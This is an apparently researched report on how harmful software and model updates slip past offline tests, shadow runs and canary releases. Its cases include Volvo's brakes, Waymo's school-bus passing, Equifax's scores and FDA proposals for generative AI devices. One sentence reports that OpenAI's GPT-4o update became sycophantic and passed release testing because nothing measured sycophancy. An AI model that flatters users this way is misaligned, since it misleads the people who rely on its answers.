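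Customers should store their tests and prompts on their own systems. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would close its evaluation tool and its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026. A customer that relied on both had to move its test suite while OpenAI was also retiring many of its older models.

### A second supplier

A contract with a second supplier protects a customer against an outage or the sudden retirement of a model. It helps less with a subtle fault, because the customer must notice the fault before switching. The second model will also make different mistakes, and prompts that work well with the first may work badly with it. Switching suppliers in an emergency is therefore a large model update with almost no time for testing.

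A backup model from a second supplier is more dependable if the customer runs the regression suite on both models and continuously sends the backup a small share of real work. This roughly doubles the testing, since either supplier can change its model. A small clinic probably can't afford it and may do better with a manual fallback.

Some customers can get the same model from another company. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, which may give a customer extra time. A customer can also run an open-weight model on its own computers and decide which version to use, when to change it and when to roll it back. The customer then needs the hardware and staff to run the model safely. It also risks altering the outputs when it changes its own serving software, as Wu and Xu found.

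### What the FDA is asking about suppliers' changes

US banks have little official help with these problems because the 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. The FDA has begun to address them for medical devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the ideas it discusses. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

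Few products are affected so far. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics points to an apparent exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, with fixed rules underneath.

The FDA's main idea for handling later changes is re-benchmarking, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer would test the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, on clinical skills and safe behaviour. If the model or prompt later changed, the manufacturer would repeat the tests and compare the results with the originals. To find negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, it would also have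 to compare the versions case by case.

A PCCP might cover some of these changes, but a manufacturer can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The plan could instead specify the tests that any replacement must pass. Innolitics compares a PCCP to software development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling a change range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to prior FDA authorisation. Prior authorisation would be hard to reconcile with suppliers' current terms. If a review took 90 days and the supplier gave 60 days' notice, the supplier would withdraw the old model a month before the manufacturer could use the new one.

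Device makers also need to know what has changed in a model, but suppliers may want to keep that secret. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a supplier would confidentially describe its model's design, training data, known failures and commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a capsule maker giving its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company that uses the capsules. Submitting a file would not mean the model was approved for any use, and would not by itself oblige the supplier to keep an old version running. The FDA also acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose information.

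The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model suppliers, wants tests of specific tasks instead of a general measure of "competency". It also asks for examples of when a shadow run would provide enough evidence for the FDA's review.

The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a study before launch measures only one version of the model. That is a sound argument for products whose models change every year, though the firm also sells testing services to their manufacturers. Lenz, a regulatory specialist, is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Lenz points out that current quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again after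 a design change, but a generative device's performance can drift even when its design stays the same. Lenz also says that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

Clinicians are more concerned with who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

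As the providers say, a doctor on a ward can't be expected to detect an overnight change in a model. The device maker that answers to the FDA may not have made the change or even known about it. Hall Render advises companies to review their controls over model versions, notice of updates, rights to audit the supplier and plans for failures. The contract should also specify how long the old version will stay available after a new one arrives. Otherwise, the device maker is responsible for a fault in the new version but has no way to return to the old one.

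## Harmful changes that pass every stage

An update can pass its offline tests, run without trouble in shadow mode, get through a canary release and still harm people. Faults tend to go undetected for one of five reasons.

| Reason | How the fault gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare conditions | The first users never meet the situation that sets it off | Volvo's brakes, 2025 |
| Incomplete fix | The correction removes one cause, but others produce the same failure | Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 |
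| Slow outcomes | The canary ends before the harm can appear | Loans and breast screening |
| Unwatched measure | Averages hold steady while some people's results shift | Equifax's credit scores, 2022 |
| Adaptation | People change how they work after the team has stopped comparing versions | Mammography, colonoscopy and driver assistance |

Only Waymo is known to have released its faulty version in phases. The Volvo and Equifax faults were in conventional code, but a fault in a retrained model can stay hidden in live use just as easily.

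### Conditions the first users never meet

On 25 April 2025, Volvo released version 3.5.14 of the brake software for some of its plug-in hybrid and electric cars. According to Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), a car with this version could lose its brakes entirely when the driver pressed the brake pedal after coasting downhill for at least 1 minute 40 seconds without touching it. This could happen only in a mode in which the electric motor slows the car, called "B" in the hybrids and "One Pedal Drive" in the electric cars. Volvo amended the report twelve days later, shortening the time to 1 minute 30 seconds and adding that drivers would get no warning.

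At 30 mph, a car covers more than three-quarters of a mile in 100 seconds. Many drivers would never coast that far downhill in that mode, and a test fleet in a flat city could drive for months without doing so. Drivers in the mountains might do it every day, and they would lose their brakes while going downhill.

Volvo received the first report on 13 May, 18 days after the release. Its engineers reproduced the fault on 11 June, and the company warned owners the next day. It knew of three accidents, with no injuries.

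NHTSA traced the fault to an over-the-air safety repair, issued under an earlier recall for rear-view cameras that could fail while the car was reversing. The brake recall covered 11,469 vehicles. On 15 July, about 1,000 of them still lacked the corrected software, and NHTSA told their owners to stop using the two modes until they had installed it. In December, Volvo replaced the camera repair with a new one, which cars that had received the first repair also needed, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025).

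Engineers could have found this fault sooner by holding each driving mode for several minutes on a long simulated slope than by doing more ordinary driving. Test scenes are often short, so they can miss faults that build up over time. A hospital could similarly test a patient-monitoring model on 24 hours of continuous signals as well as on short clips. Volvo's case also shows why a team should choose tests based on what an update installs rather than its purpose. For example, a camera repair that also installs new brake software needs a full set of brake tests.

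### A fix that leaves the failure in place

Waymo says its trouble with school buses began as a behavioural regression. After the release of 20 August 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. The company traces this to an older feature that moves its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused the problem before. The update left the feature unchanged but altered the predictions it relied on.

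That account may not explain every violation. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, has videos dating from the first week of classes in August. Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September, and the first event it links to the fault was on 22 September. If cars were passing buses in August, some may have received the release early, or the older software may have had a similar problem.

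Waymo's monitoring recorded the September event, and its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. The public learned of the problem from a video of a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the investigation the agency opened on 17 October. Austin's school district then checked footage from its bus cameras and found the violations, none of which its bus drivers had reported.

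Waymo installed its fix between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout only began on 5 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

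Later incidents are harder to explain that way. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations when federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry on 23 January 2026. The district recorded 19 of these in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year and four in the next nine weeks, two or three of which were holidays. The rate therefore fell from about 1.5 to about 0.6 per school week. The fix probably helped, although the numbers are small and Waymo may have changed how much it drove near the buses.

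One of the incidents after Waymo corrected its software in November had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up students and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five human drivers passed the same bus.

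NHTSA opened its inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports. That is encouraging, but some violations go uncited, including the one Waymo recorded in September 2025. Waymo has also said it believes the corrected software does better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if it does, the cars could still illegally pass more buses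 than they did before August 2025.

A replayed scene could have revealed the original fault if it continued until the bus had pulled in its stop arm. If it ended once the car had stopped, the car would have passed. Live tests during the summer holidays would have met very few school buses. For the correction, Waymo needed to test whether the car stays stopped until the bus has finished, whatever might make it move. It could also have asked school districts for their camera footage in September, when it first saw a car drive on too early.

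### Outcomes that arrive after the canary ends

Suppose a bank gives a new lending model a four-week canary release. The first monthly payment is due 30 days after the bank makes a loan, and the bank counts the loan as a default when a payment is 90 days overdue, so it can't record any defaults on the new model's loans during the release.

| Event | First loan in the canary | Last loan in the canary |
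|---|---|---|
| Bank makes the loan | Day 0 | Day 27 |
| Canary ends | Day 28 | Day 28 |
| First payment is due | Day 30 | Day 57 |
| Default, if the borrower never pays | Day 120 | Day 147 |
| Default, if the borrower makes six payments and then stops | Day 300 | Day 327 |

When the canary ends, no borrower can be even a day late yet, so the default rate is zero for both models, however bad the new one is. If the bank treats this as a pass and uses the new model for all 6,000 of its monthly loans, it will make about 18,000 more loans before the first canary loan can default. If 6% of those loans default instead of 5%, the bank will have about 180 extra defaults.

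Day 120 is also too early to judge the model fairly, because the only borrowers who have defaulted by then are those who never made a payment. Some of them committed fraud, so their defaults are weak evidence of how well the model scores honest borrowers. The bank would do better to keep some applicants on the old model for longer and compare loans of the same age. Lenders rarely publish failures of this kind, so outsiders can't tell how often lenders have wrongly trusted a short canary.

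Breast screening has even longer delays. The most serious mistake a model can make is to help clear a woman whose cancer then appears before her next screening. Doctors call such a cancer an interval cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial, which began enrolling in April 2021, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. By August 2023 its researchers had reported that screening detected more cancers in the AI group, 6.1 per 1,000 women against 5.1, but they did not publish the rates of interval cancer until early 2026. Those rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. AI support had therefore not made screening less safe by this measure, but it would have taken just as long to find out if it had.

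A hospital that updates such a model has far fewer patients. At the standard rate in the Swedish trial, it would need to follow about 5,100 women for two years to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of interval cancers. To get an earlier warning, it can run both versions on stored mammograms from women who later developed an interval cancer and count the cancers each version misses. However, the stored images may come from older machines.

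### No alarm on the measure that moved

Equifax, a credit bureau, sells scores that US lenders use to approve loans and set interest rates. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculated them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), a US regulator, found that some scoring models then received information calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date was a year old, a card payment missed 25 months ago would look only 13 months old, and a recent missed payment usually hurts a score more than an older one.

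Equifax corrected the fault on 8 April. By its own analysis, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have got worse credit terms as a result. Equifax had also sold some of the incorrect inputs to other companies, which may have used them to calculate incorrect scores.

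The scoring formulas had not changed, so checking their version numbers would not have revealed the fault. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into live service and lacked adequate procedures for updating its code. The fault became widely known only in August, when newspapers reported it. It had lasted 22 days, which suggests that no working alarm covered changes in individual people's scores.

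An alarm on the average score would probably not have gone off. Suppose Equifax scored 30 million people in those three weeks and 600,000 of them lost 20 points each. The average would have fallen by 0.4 points. Scores vary from person to person by roughly 100 points, so a canary that compared the averages of two random groups would need about 770,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

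Rerunning the same people's files through the old and new code is far more sensitive. If 2% of scores change, a sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one changed score. When an update is not supposed to alter any scores, one change is enough reason to stop it. But a team that ran this comparison only on release day could miss a date fault. If the fixed date happened to be that day's, every score would be right at first and the errors would grow with time. The team should therefore repeat the comparison daily, or run it with the computer's clock set forward.

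That March, another Equifax coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but was still removing the duplicates in November. In the process, it found 10,000 more that its systems had created since at least January 2020. The oldest had gone uncorrected for more than two years.

A team can't set an alarm on every measure. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed release testing because no test measured sycophancy. Comparing individual outputs helps here too, because a reviewer who reads the cases where two versions differ most may notice a kind of change that nobody thought to measure.

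### People who change after the update

Users may take months to settle into new habits, and most canary releases end before then. No published study appears to follow clinicians or drivers through an update from one version of a model to the next in everyday use. The closest evidence comes from studies of people before and after they began using such software.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They analyzed 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the rate of biopsies rose by almost 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. The FDA had approved the first such product in 1998. The researchers found the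 problem because they could link radiologists' decisions to later cancer diagnoses. A test of the software alone would not have revealed it, because the extra biopsies depended on how radiologists responded to the marks.

Using AI can also change how well people work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

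If the fall in doctors' unassisted performance is real, it can distort the results of a canary release. A hospital that compares assisted and unassisted examinations by the same doctors will see the AI's advantage grow, partly because the doctors are getting worse without it. Switching the AI off after a fault would then leave patients worse off than before the hospital bought it.

Drivers also relax as they get used to automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues filmed 20 volunteers who drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small, but the result suggests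 that a one-week canary would overstate how closely drivers supervise a new version.

To catch such changes, a team has to keep measuring people as well as the model. A hospital can track how often each radiologist overrules the model and how many patients each one recalls, and continue for several months after the release. It can also add test cases with known answers, including some the model gets wrong. Airport security uses a similar method to keep its staff alert, adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The hospital has to remove the test cases before they affect a patient's care.

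### How long faults take to surface

Recall records suggest that many faults in AI medical devices surface long after any canary release would have ended. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the rest came later.

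These figures don't show how long each fault had been in use. The study counts from the device's authorisation, so a recall in the third year could concern an update released the week before. The share of early recalls is also probably too high, because many of the devices were new and had not had time for a late one. And a fault that produces believable wrong answers may never lead to a recall. A better measure would be the time from the release of the faulty version to the discovery of the fault, but no study of AI devices appears to have calculated this. Car recall reports often contain the necessary dates. They show 18 days from release to the first report of Volvo's brake fault, and 33 days from release to the first known event for Waymo's school-bus fault.

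Defenders of staged release can reply that it limits harm even from faults it fails to catch. If Equifax had sent only 5% of its requests to the new code and still taken 22 days to correct it, about 30,000 people would have had scores at least 10 points too low, instead of 600,000.

How much harm staging prevents depends on what delays the discovery of a fault. If a company notices a fault only after five people have complained, a smaller release takes longer to produce five complaints, and the fault harms about as many people before then. Staging prevents much more harm when discovery takes a fixed time, because fewer people are exposed during that time. Volvo's case had both kinds of delay. With a tenth as many cars on the faulty software, the first report might have taken six months instead of 18 days. But only a tenth as many drivers would have been at risk during the 29 days that engineers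 then needed to reproduce the fault.

Staging helps only while the release stays small. By day 120, the lender in the worked timeline would have made about 18,300 loans with the new model if it had moved all its lending over after a four-week canary at 5%, compared with 1,200 if it had stayed at 5% throughout. But if the new model is better, waiting leaves most applicants with the worse one for those extra months.
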